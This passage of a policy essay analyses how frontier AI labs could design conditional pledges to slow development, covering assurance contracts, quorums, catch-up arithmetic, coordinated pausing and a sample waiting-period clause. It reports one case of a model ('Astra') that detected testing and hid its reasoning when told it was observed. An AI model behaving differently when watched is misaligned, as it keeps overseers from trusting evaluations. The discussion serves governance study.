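Tennenholtz's program also has a more practical weakness: if one player's copy has an extra comma, the texts no longer match and both players defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call his equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They study programs that run the opponent's program instead of comparing texts, so that two programs that act alike get the same treatment. Labs could more easily avoid the problem by signing identical text. Separate pledges could also work, since *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that a set of one-sided conditional commitments can be equivalent to a joint one. But if two labs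 define a "training run" differently, each might keep its own pledge without meeting the other's condition.

### Paying labs to sign

A pledge that is safe to sign may still attract no signatures. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates the problem with the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A resident who helps alone loses 100 in wasted effort. If everyone helps, each gains 900, but a resident who stays at home while the others build gains 950. The mayor then announces that work will start only if everyone signs up, so nobody can waste effort or free-ride. This is an assurance contract, in which people contribute only if enough others do.

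But the town hall could still end up empty. If walking there takes even a little effort, residents who expect nobody else to come will stay at home. For a lab, the equivalent would be legal fees, executives' time and the risk of a leak revealing that it was ready to slow down.

Tabarrok proposes paying signers if too few others sign. He calls this a dominant assurance contract, because signing becomes the best choice whatever the others do. In the five-lab game, suppose a sponsor promises each signer 0.5 if fewer than five labs sign.

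| | At least one other lab refuses | All four other labs sign |
|---|---|---|
| This lab signs | 0.5 | 2 |
| This lab refuses | 0 | 0 |

Signing is better in both columns, so all five labs sign, and the sponsor never has to pay. This result depends on requiring every lab to sign. If four signatures were enough, a lab that was sure the other four would sign could refuse and get 4.

It also depends on every lab gaining from the pledge. If one lab sees no danger and refuses on principle, the other four sign and the sponsor owes them 2 in total. Meta's chief executive has rejected joint safety standards, so a sponsor that required Meta's signature might well have to pay. Tabarrok finds a similar weakness when people know only their own valuations. In one of his cases, there are many participants, with valuations spread evenly from zero upwards, and the contract has only a 50% chance of succeeding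 under the terms that earn the sponsor most.

In Tabarrok's model, a business funds the payment and recovers its money by charging the signers when the contract succeeds. A pledge to slow down would bring in no such income, so the sponsor would have to value the restraint itself. The most plausible sponsors are charitable foundations and governments. The sum might be manageable, because a failed pledge slows nobody down and the payment only has to outweigh what a lab loses by signing one. That could mean millions of dollars instead of billions, although the damage from a leak is hard to estimate. The labs could set up a common fund themselves, but one of them would have to pay in first.

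The offer might encourage labs to sign before any money is paid. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024) shows that organisers of strong projects are more likely to offer such payments, because they are less likely to have to make them. Similarly, if a foundation privately sounded out all five labs and then put its own money at risk, each lab would have a reason to expect the others to sign.

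### Conditional promises in the laboratory

Reischmann tested his rule at Heidelberg University on 195 people, most of them students, in groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, every participant had 10 points to keep or put into a common project, and each contribution gave every member of the group 6 points. In some groups, participants simply chose whether to contribute. In the rest, they stated how many other members had to contribute before they would. Participants earned €11.55 on average for a session of up to an hour. The table gives contribution rates over the last ten rounds.

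| | Conditional offers | Plain choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits, and everyone knows it | 93% | 60% |
| Each person has a 20% chance of not benefiting, and only that person knows | 81% | 53% |

The rates in the second row cover only the people who benefited. When everyone's payoffs were known, every group with conditional offers had four or five contributors in each of the last four rounds. But conditional offers did better than plain choice only after practice in the early rounds, and rival labs may not get many attempts. Under private information, some participants tried to free-ride near the end, and contributions in their groups collapsed.

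*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018), published in a peer-reviewed journal, reports the same advantage for conditional offers. In a follow-up, *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2019), participants could offer to contribute a chosen amount if the group's total reached a certain level. When everyone knew the payoffs, almost 80 percent of outcomes left no way to make one person better off without making another worse off.

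Groups can also build up contributions gradually. Kurzban et al. (2001) ran games in which players could see one another's contributions as they made them, and found that letting players commit to an amount could raise the total. Most players would give as much as the group's lowest contributor, or slightly more. Labs might therefore begin with a small restraint and increase it together, but the least willing lab would limit how fast they could do so.

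Paying contributors when a contract fails has also done fairly well in tests. Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, gave contributors to a failed project their money back plus a bonus proportional to what they had offered. People responded broadly as the theory predicts, with some systematic deviations. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, found that bonuses could raise the success rate by half or more, even when offered only to early contributors. A sponsor might therefore need to offer bonuses only to the first labs to sign. Tabarrok wrote in August 2026 that the bonuses "work", in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* on his blog, Marginal Revolution, though he invented the idea and co-authored several of the tests.

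Reischmann's experiment used students playing for about €12, but the small stakes may not be the most important difference from frontier labs. A computer took the points as soon as a participant's condition was met, so nobody could make an offer and then keep the money. The experiment therefore tested whether conditional offers help people start to cooperate, but not whether people keep their word. The payoffs were also more favorable than in the five-lab game. Two contributors could both profit, since each gave up 10 points and got back 12, whereas four labs must show restraint before any of them gains.

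Firms might do better than students at working out which conditions to state, because they have lawyers, analysts and more time. But they would also have more time to look for ways round the pledge. In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok argues that his contracts could pay for bridges and canals but that fleets and armies may need different institutions. Restraint is more like an army than a bridge, because it lasts only as long as the signers keep supplying it.

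## How many rivals must sign, and which ones?

The drafters of a pledge can require every lab to sign or let the pledge take effect even if one refuses. In the five-lab game, restraint lowers a lab's own payoff by 3 and raises every lab's payoff by 1. With an activation quorum of five, the pledge takes effect only if all five labs sign, so no lab can free-ride on the others' restraint, but any one lab can block the pledge by refusing.

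With a quorum of four, the pledge still takes effect if one lab refuses to sign. But the lab that stays out does best, so each lab would prefer to stay out while the others sign. The table shows the payoffs when exactly the required number of labs sign.

| Quorum | Each signer gets | Each lab outside gets | All five together get | Refusals the pledge survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | (none outside) | 10 | 0 |
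| 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Three signers only break even, so a quorum of three gives them no reason to sign.

### Accidents and holdouts

Suppose each of five labs has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing for a nonstrategic reason, such as a board that dislikes the wording, and signs otherwise. A quorum of five would then be met 59 percent of the time, and a quorum of four 92 percent. If such refusals were the only concern, a quorum of four would be much better.

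Strategic labs would undo most of that advantage. Under a quorum of four, a lab gains 1 by signing if exactly three others sign, because its signature activates the pledge. If all four others sign, it loses 2 by signing, because it gets 2 when it could have had 4. Suppose the labs decide in private and each signs with probability *q*. A lab is indifferent between signing and refusing when

4*q*³(1 − *q*) × 1 = *q*⁴ × 2,

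which gives *q* = 2/3. At that rate, four or more labs sign only 46 percent of the time. The labs could do better by agreeing in advance which of them stays out, but each would want to be that lab.

Game theorists call this a game of chicken. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, finds the same game among countries deciding whether to join a treaty. He adds that if they decide one after another, the early ones refuse and the last ones have to sign. A lab therefore gains by refusing early and convincingly. Meta's chief executive may well sincerely reject joint safety standards, but he would have reason to say the same if he hoped the other labs would go ahead without Meta.

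### Would four willing labs really give up?

A quorum of five works only if the labs believe that four signers would go back to racing if the fifth refused. Those four could instead write a new pledge with a quorum of four and get 1 each. If the fifth lab expects them to do that, it will refuse to sign and get 4.

Barrett turns this problem into a limit on numbers. In his model, a country that cooperates pays a cost *c* and gains *d* for every country that cooperates, itself included. He requires that an agreement survive renegotiation: if one country stays out, the others must have nothing to gain by cooperating without it. Full cooperation among *N* countries then requires

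*N* ≤ (*d* + *c*)/*d*.

In the five-lab game, *c* is 3 and *d* is 1, so the limit is four labs. The model therefore predicts that four will sign and one will free-ride.

Oddly, the limit rises when cooperation is worth less. If each lab lost 4 instead of 3 by restraining itself, five restrained labs would each come out 1 ahead, but four would gain nothing overall. The four would have no reason to continue alone, so their threat to abandon the pledge if the fifth left would be credible. In Barrett's most extreme example, 150 countries each lose 149 by cooperating and gain 1 per cooperator. All 150 can sustain the agreement, but each is only 1 better off. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already used two other models to argue that treaties without an outside enforcer can do little.

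This pessimism depends on how easily the parties can renegotiate. Barrett assumes that diplomats can meet whenever they like, and he warns that this assumption is less convincing for firms that cannot legally negotiate in the open. If a lab's antitrust lawyers took months to approve one text, they might not approve a second quickly, which would make a quorum of five more believable. Barrett also notes that where firms may lawfully cooperate, a court can enforce their contract, so it need not be self-enforcing.

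### Choosing the quorum before choosing a side

Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, ask why countries that want to free-ride agree to a quorum that might stop them. In their model, countries first set the quorum, then decide whether to sign, then choose their policies. Some of the countries form a coalition, and the quorum keeps members from leaving. Even countries that don't intend to sign may support the quorum.

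The five-lab game suggests one reason. Suppose the labs vote on a quorum before any of them knows whether it will sign, and each expects to have the same chance of signing. A quorum of five is worth 2 to each lab. A quorum of four is worth 1.6, because a lab has a four-fifths chance of signing and getting 1, and a one-fifth chance of staying out and getting 4. A quorum of three is worth 1.2. Every lab would therefore vote for five, though a lab that already expected to be the outsider would prefer four.

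*The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) tested such votes on 72 people in groups of six. In each of 20 rounds, members first voted on how many of them must join a coalition before it took effect. They could see one another's votes and change their own for a minute. Then each decided whether to join, while a screen showed how many others had joined or refused. Those who joined gave up 10 points if the coalition formed. In half the groups, each member's contribution gave everyone about 4.5 points. In the other half, contributions beyond the third added nothing, so the group earned most if exactly three people joined.

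| | Every contribution counts | Only three contributions count |
|---|---|---|
| Best quorum for the group | 6 | 3 |
| Rounds in which the group chose it | 72% | 49% |
| How often it then succeeded | 95% | 47% |
| Rounds in which any coalition formed | 85% | 47.5% |
| Share of the highest possible earnings | 87.5% | 68.7% |

When only three contributions counted, members of a coalition of three gained about 3.5 points each, while the people outside it gained about 13.5. The groups chose a quorum of three 59 times and failed to meet it 31 times. In 18 of those failures, the person who blocked the coalition had voted for that quorum. McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal payoffs: people may want such a coalition to exist but refuse to be one of the three who contribute.

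Labs are closer to the groups in which every contribution counts, because each lab that restrains itself makes a disaster less likely. A few of those groups tried a quorum smaller than the full six members. A quorum of five succeeded in 11 of 14 rounds and a quorum of four in 3 of 8, compared with 82 of 86 for the full six. These numbers are small, and groups that chose a lower quorum may already have had an uncooperative member.

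In *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (2012), Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt avoided that problem by imposing the quorum themselves. In their experiment, 196 people, mostly students, played ten rounds in groups of four. Members of a coalition had to contribute all 20 of their points, and each point contributed gave everyone in the group 0.4 points.

| Rule | Rounds in which a coalition formed | Average contribution (out of 20) |
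|---|---|---|
| All four must join | 57% | 13.6 |
| Three are enough | 44% | 9.3 |
| Ask for four, then settle for three | 53% | 12.4 |

The looser rule brought no statistically significant gain in how often coalitions formed, and it led to clearly lower contributions. Participants were also less likely to join under the looser rule if a coalition of three had formed in the previous round. The fallback rule reduced the share of rounds with a full coalition from 57 to 35 percent, though the difference was only weakly significant. This drop is consistent with some people holding out because they know a second offer is coming.

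The full quorum did much better in McEvoy's experiment than in Gerber's. The experiments differed in several ways, including group size and payoffs. McEvoy's participants could also see when their own refusal would make the coalition fail, while Gerber's had to decide at the same time. This difference matters for the design of a pledge because a custodian who keeps every signature secret to protect labs from embarrassment also keeps the last lab from knowing that the pledge depends on it. The custodian could solve this by privately telling a lab when its signature is the only one missing.

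### Headcounts, shares and lists

A headcount is the simplest quorum, but it treats all signers alike. Four small labs could activate a pledge while the largest lab kept racing. Treaties often address this by also requiring that the signers account for a minimum share of the problem. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of ozone-depleting substances. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 countries. According to the UN's treaty text, these had to include developed countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions.

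Iceland's ratification met the Kyoto Protocol's requirement for 55 countries, and Russia's met the requirement for a share of emissions, according to Cliffipedia's *List of parties to the Kyoto Protocol*. The treaty took effect in February 2005. A small emitter like Iceland could be the 55th country, but only a large emitter could have supplied the missing share of emissions.

For labs, computing power is the natural measure of share. Suppose five labs hold 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 percent of the group's total, and the pledge takes effect once labs holding 75 percent have signed. The largest lab has a veto, because the other four hold only 65 percent. The three largest labs, with 80 percent, could activate the pledge by themselves. Also requiring at least four labs to sign would prevent that and keep the largest lab's veto.

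The signatories' share of computing power is also harder to check than their number. Labs can rent computing power, move it between projects and keep the total confidential. The Montreal and Kyoto protocols measured shares in a past year, so no country could change its weight by acting differently during the negotiations. A lab pledge could use a past year too, but its figures would become outdated much faster than a treaty's.

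The remaining option is to name the labs. A list leaves no doubt about who must sign, but it gives each lab on it a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only 180 days after every state on its list has ratified it, as Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) explains. The list names the 44 states that had nuclear power or research reactors when diplomats negotiated the treaty. According to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, nine of them have still not ratified it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

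After thirty years the treaty is still not in force. In 2023 only eight listed states had yet to ratify it, but Russia then withdrew its ratification, raising the number to nine. Papua New Guinea has ratified since, according to the treaty's organisation, CTBTO, but it isn't on the list, so the treaty is no closer to taking effect. Egypt, which has no nuclear weapons, can block the treaty just as the United States can.

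A list of labs would have the same weakness and would go out of date sooner. Companies merge, change their names and fall behind, and a new lab can reach the frontier within a few years. The drafters could reduce these problems by naming only the labs whose absence would make the pledge pointless, and requiring a minimum number of the others to sign. They should also be wary of a lab that insists on naming an unlikely signer, since it may want credit for a pledge that never takes effect.

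### Deadlines, early starts and a sliding scale

The test-ban treaty has no deadline for ratification, so states can put off ratifying it indefinitely. Labs' positions change faster than states' do, so their signatures should lapse if too few labs have signed by a short deadline. The labs could then try again with a lower quorum, but announcing that plan in advance would encourage them to hold out, as Gerber's fallback rule may have done.

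Some obligations can take effect before the quorum is reached. Supporters of the test ban have suggested that ratification by all five original nuclear powers could bring the treaty and its inspections into force provisionally, according to an article from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Signers of a lab pledge could begin with measures that would put them at little disadvantage if they acted alone, such as agreeing on definitions or admitting evaluators, while the more burdensome restraint would wait until enough rivals had signed.

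A sliding scale also changes what the holdout can gain. Suppose each signer restrains itself by 40 percent if four labs sign and fully if five do. If costs and benefits shrink in proportion, the payoffs for one lab are as follows.

| Other labs that sign | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| This lab signs | 0 | 0.4 | 2 |
| This lab refuses | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

Signing is now never worse than refusing, and it is better whenever at least three others sign. A lone holdout gets 1.6 from the other four labs' restraint, less than the 2 it would get by joining. If it refuses anyway, the other four still get 0.4 each. In this game, a lone holdout would do better by joining whenever the level of restraint set for four signers is below 50 percent.

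But Barrett's objection applies here too. Once the fifth lab had clearly refused, the four signers would want to raise their restraint from 40 to 100 percent, because each would then get 1. If the fifth lab expected this, it would hold out as before. The pledge could require the fifth lab's signature for any increase, but the four could agree to drop that rule. The rule's best protection may be the time and legal difficulty of negotiating a new text.

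### Which labs would have to be in?

The obvious American candidates in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta. The first three are planning a standards body together. If all five were as alike as the labs in the game, those three would need a fourth signer to gain anything from restraint.

Real labs differ in capability, and the two outside the standards body have recently been somewhat behind. On the Capabilities Index of Epoch AI, a research group, OpenAI's best model scored 160 in spring 2026, Meta's 155 and xAI's (now SpaceXAI's) 154. The top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so Meta and xAI were roughly four to five months behind. Newer models will have changed those gaps since. But the spring gaps suggest that if the three leading labs stopped improving their models, the other two would catch up within half a year.

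A workable quorum might therefore consist of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and at least one of the other two, with stricter limits if both join. Each of the three leading labs would have a veto, which seems acceptable because none of them would be likely to slow down while another raced ahead. The pledge would also have to bind any company that bought a signer or took over its models.

### How long could the signers hold back?

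Chinese developers would probably not be among the first signers, so the pledge would last only as long as the signers could tolerate a shrinking lead. If outsiders start *L* months behind and keep improving at the frontier's pre-pledge speed, while the signers slow to a fraction *f* of that speed, the outsiders catch up after *L*/(1 − *f*) months.

| Outsiders' lag at the start | Signers stop | Signers go at half speed | Signers go at three-quarters speed |
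|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

These times depend heavily on how fast the outsiders improve. With a six-month lag and signers at half speed, outsiders who improved 20 percent faster than assumed would catch up in under 9 months. If they improved 20 percent more slowly, perhaps because they had relied on copying the signers' newest models, they would need 20 months. The signers would probably want to end or loosen the pledge before they lost their whole lead, so it would probably hold unchanged for less time than these figures.

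A longer pledge doesn't necessarily add safety, because outsiders may catch up. Suppose the signers would reach some dangerous ability in six months at their old speed, and outsiders trail by six months. If the signers go at half speed, both groups reach it after 12 months. If the signers stop altogether, the outsiders still reach it after 12 months. In both cases the world gains six months, the length of the original lead. This is the arithmetic behind Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

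Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the limit stricter. Such a developer can defeat the purpose of the pledge without overtaking the signers, just by releasing a model with the dangerous ability. Users who have signed nothing can then remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

Chinese companies have shown some willingness to make joint commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that seventeen of them, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. The signers promised to test models before release and throughout their use. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks,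 but it did not publish the results. The reported promises cover testing and risk management but not the speed of development, so they are not a precedent for rivals agreeing to slow down.

American policy also gives Chinese labs a reason to refuse to sign. Amodei wants the United States to seek safety coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", which restrict China's access to advanced chips. The controls may lengthen the American lead, which would let American labs slow down for longer without being overtaken. But a Chinese lab that signed would be agreeing to stay behind American companies whose government is trying to hold it back.

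For this reason, it would be unwise to make the pledge's start depend on Chinese signatures. American labs could instead commit to a fixed term shorter than their lead, and extend it only if the main outsiders had joined or were still far enough behind. They would have to agree on how to measure the gap before signing, because a model can be months behind on one test and level on another, and a lab that wanted to race again would cite the test on which its rivals looked closest.

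## What exactly should the signers promise to do?

Labs could all sign a pledge to "slow down" and still disagree about what they had promised. Amodei wrote in September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Musk, who had endorsed Amodei's essay, added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A lab that kept training models at full speed but delayed their release would meet Musk's version of the pledge but not Amodei's. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted companies to coordinate to "slow down future development as needed", as Ghaffary and Metz reported in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*, but he left open who would decide when a slowdown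 was needed.

A promise to slow down also needs a baseline, usually the lab's own plans, which its rivals can't see. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post about Anthropic's six-week training delay, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date. The blogger accepts that there probably was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Still, a lab that had promised to start six weeks late could first make its planned date six weeks earlier, and then start when it had always intended to.

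Arms-control negotiators have usually limited things that the other side could observe. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* gives the example of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where nobody could detect them from a distance. Later agreements capped missiles, which satellites can count. Satellites can't measure how fast a lab is improving its models, so a pledge needs to restrict particular acts on particular dates.

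### The parts of a usable obligation

| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When does the duty begin? | A lab trains a more capable model |
| Required act | What must the lab do or stop doing? | Keep the model out of AI research |
| Measure | How can anyone tell? | Scores on agreed tests, and records of the model's use |
| Condition for lifting | When does the duty end? | After 60 days |
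| Adjudicator | Who settles disputes? | The custodian |

The trigger is separate from the activation quorum. The pledge takes effect once enough labs have signed, but a signer may have nothing to do until the trigger occurs. Anthropic's June sentence includes a rough trigger, that other frontier developers verifiably slow down, but does not specify the other four parts.

### Coordinated pausing

The fullest early design came from two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*. Their scheme has five steps:

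1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and publishes no related research.
3. The developer or a third party notifies the other developers, who take the same measures with their own similar models.
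4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only after meeting a safety threshold. This could be stricter than the danger threshold that started the pause, with harder and more varied tests.

A mutual pledge extends an if-then commitment to a lab's rivals. If one lab fails a test and pauses, its rivals also stop similar work. The lab is then less likely to fall behind than if it paused alone, so it has less reason to hide the failure. The pledge also gives all the labs a reason to share safety research, since any lab's failure can stop work at the others.

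Alaga and Schuett compare four ways to run the scheme.

| Version | Who decides when to resume | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Each developer | The most feasible, but worse than the other three |
| Agreement among developers | The developers together | Better than pressure, but they doubt that labs would sign a binding contract |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | Close to the best balance of desirable and feasible |
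| Legal requirement | A regulator | The eventual goal, with the best compliance, but slow to enact |

If the labs relied on public pressure, they would publish their test results so that outsiders could object before a release. But nobody could make them pause, and a single lab that ignored the pressure might be enough to cause severe harm. If the labs signed a contract instead, they would monitor one another and an arbitrator would settle disputes. A lab that broke the contract would pay a fine, but it might decide that racing was worth the money.

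With a shared auditor, each lab signs a separate contract with the same testing organisation. If one lab fails a test, the auditor may tell the others, and no lab may resume after a pause without the auditor's permission. The labs don't have to discuss pausing with each other, which may lower the antitrust risk. But they may hesitate to give one organisation this much power, since a pause could cost them billions of dollars. If each lab chose its own auditor instead, the labs would struggle to agree on one danger threshold, and a lab that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

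A legal requirement would give the decision to a regulator answerable to the public. But the labs might lobby to weaken the requirement, and a government friendly to the industry might not enforce it.

The second and third versions would be mutual conditional pledges if each contract took effect only once the other labs had signed. Alaga and Schuett think the two are about equally feasible, but they prefer the shared auditor because they think it would work better. Its tests would be more consistent, and an outside tester has less reason than a lab to overlook a problem.

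They leave it to later research to decide how dangerous a result must be to start a pause, and which other models count as "similar". They also acknowledge that nobody had yet tested the scheme's benefits in practice. In a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent agreed with the principle that labs should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but the experts did not have to agree on what counted as sufficiently dangerous.

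### Comparing the obligations on offer

| Obligation | What an outsider could check | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | Whether large training runs have stopped | Improve methods on small models, then catch up |
| Cap on training compute | Chips and electricity, but not what they are used for | Record training as something else |
| Delay before release | The release date | Use the model inside the company meanwhile |
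| Waiting period before a model helps build the next | Internal records of the model's use | Use a slightly different model |
| Capability limit tied to safeguards | Scores on agreed tests | Improve abilities that the tests miss |

A release delay is the easiest of these to check and does the least to slow development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count it as pacing, because capabilities grow just as fast inside the lab. A delay may still help the signers keep their lead over Chinese developers, who learn from American models after release. But it also hides each signer's progress from the others for longer, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model such secrecy can make mutual pacing collapse.

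A full pause sounds stricter, but people could keep using today's products while it lasted, as Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. Alaga and Schuett would go further and restrict products similar to the dangerous model. The effect of a pause also depends on what else stops. If researchers keep improving their methods with small models, Alaga and Schuett warn, capabilities could jump when large training runs resume. Anthropic's six-week delay applied only to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by just two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

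A compute cap uses numbers that labs and their suppliers already keep. However, a data centre that is training a new model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions, and Amodei conceded that limits on inputs may be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express. Caps may also slow progress less than expected, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. If a lab has been quadrupling its training compute every year, halving that compute returns the lab to where it was six months earlier. Lifland would still rather cap the computing power that labs use for AI research than block dangerous models until their safeguards improve, because he expects blocking models to cause disputes that the current science of risk assessment can't settle.

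### Altman and Brockman's limit on intelligence

OpenAI proposed a rule of that second kind on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They reasoned that even a system that shared human values might escape human control if it was far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

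To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next pieces of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct piece of text a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. With a one-in-five chance, its perplexity is 5, so a lower score is better. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress, although rivals could learn from the figures.

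The measure has serious weaknesses, some of which Pachocki admitted, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Labs' scores are hard to compare, and perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A lab near the limit could therefore train its model to reason better without changing its perplexity. OpenAI also calculates its scores from internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Amodei still welcomed the idea as a step towards a common measure.

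The memo gives a trigger and a condition for going further, but not where the first limit lies, who would check it or what would follow a breach. Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" and wrote that the details would matter a lot. One detail is whether labs must prove safety or others must prove danger. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. A lab could release a model after an inconclusive test if others had to prove danger, but not under the memo's principle that developers must demonstrate adequate safeguards.

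### How much would a waiting period delay?

Anthropic announced a waiting period on the same day as OpenAI's memo, meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. According to *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait from every frontier lab, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend.

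The table gives two estimates of how far these waits would delay later milestones. The first two results columns are Lifland's, and the third is from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
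| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Both estimates rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, so they support each other less than they seem to. Lifland also stresses that his figures are the midpoints of wide ranges. The estimated delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while the newest one is on hold.

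A rough calculation gives a similar result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. At that rate, the company would lose almost 30 days of progress if it went 60 days without any AI help. It would lose less if it could still use the previous model. The loss from each wait would grow as AI did more of the research.

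Häggström considers the 14 days inadequate and compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Amodei presents the wait as an experiment that Anthropic may lengthen, and argues that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Lifland sees some value in the practice. But even the 60-day version is much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped in September to gain from slowing down.

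### A sample clause

A waiting period is still a good obligation to draft, because a lab has already adopted one with fairly concrete terms. The clause below and its numbers are invented. The clause would apply once the pledge was in force.

> **Waiting period**
>
> 1. A signer's Baseline is its most capable model when this pledge takes effect. When a more capable model completes a waiting period, that model becomes the Baseline.
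> 2. When a signer finishes training a model that scores at least 3 points above its Baseline on the Agreed Tests, it must notify the Custodian within two days.
> 3. For 60 days after training ends, the signer must not use that model in research intended to make future models more capable. Research intended to improve safety or security is exempt.
> 4. After 60 days, the signer may use the model freely.
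> 5. The Custodian decides any dispute about this clause.

The baseline compares each signer's models with that signer's earlier ones. Anthropic's wording applies only to advances in "the frontier", so a lab in fourth place might train one better model after another without ever being covered. Under the baseline, small improvements also add up, so a lab that improves its model by one point at a time reaches the limit on the third step. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait covers every such improvement.

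A signer could still get around this clause in two ways. Labs save copies of a model during training, so researchers could use a copy from a week before the end, which would be almost as capable as the final version but would never have "finished training". They could also have the new model write training material for a smaller one, then use the smaller one in their research.

A lab could also use the exemption for safety research to get around the pledge. Alaga and Schuett point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, makes models safer but can also make them more capable. A lab could use its new model to improve such methods, record the project as safety research, and apply the results to its next model. Tech Trenches makes the same complaint about Anthropic's rule, which lets the company itself decide what counts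 as safety work.

An amended clause could deal with both.

> **Waiting period (amended)**
>
> 1. A signer's Baseline is its most capable model when this pledge takes effect and, after that, its most capable model to complete a waiting period.
> 2. The Embedded Evaluator must test each new model, including any copy saved during training, before the signer uses it in AI research.
> 3. A model is Covered if it scores at least 3 points above the Baseline on the Agreed Tests. Until a Covered Model completes its wait, any model trained on its output is also Covered, whatever its score.
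> 4. For 60 days after the Evaluator records that a model is Covered, the signer must not use it in AI research, except under paragraph 5.
> 5. The Evaluator may approve safety or security work in advance. In total, this work may use no more than 2 percent of the signer's research computing power. The signer must not use the results to train another model until the wait ends.
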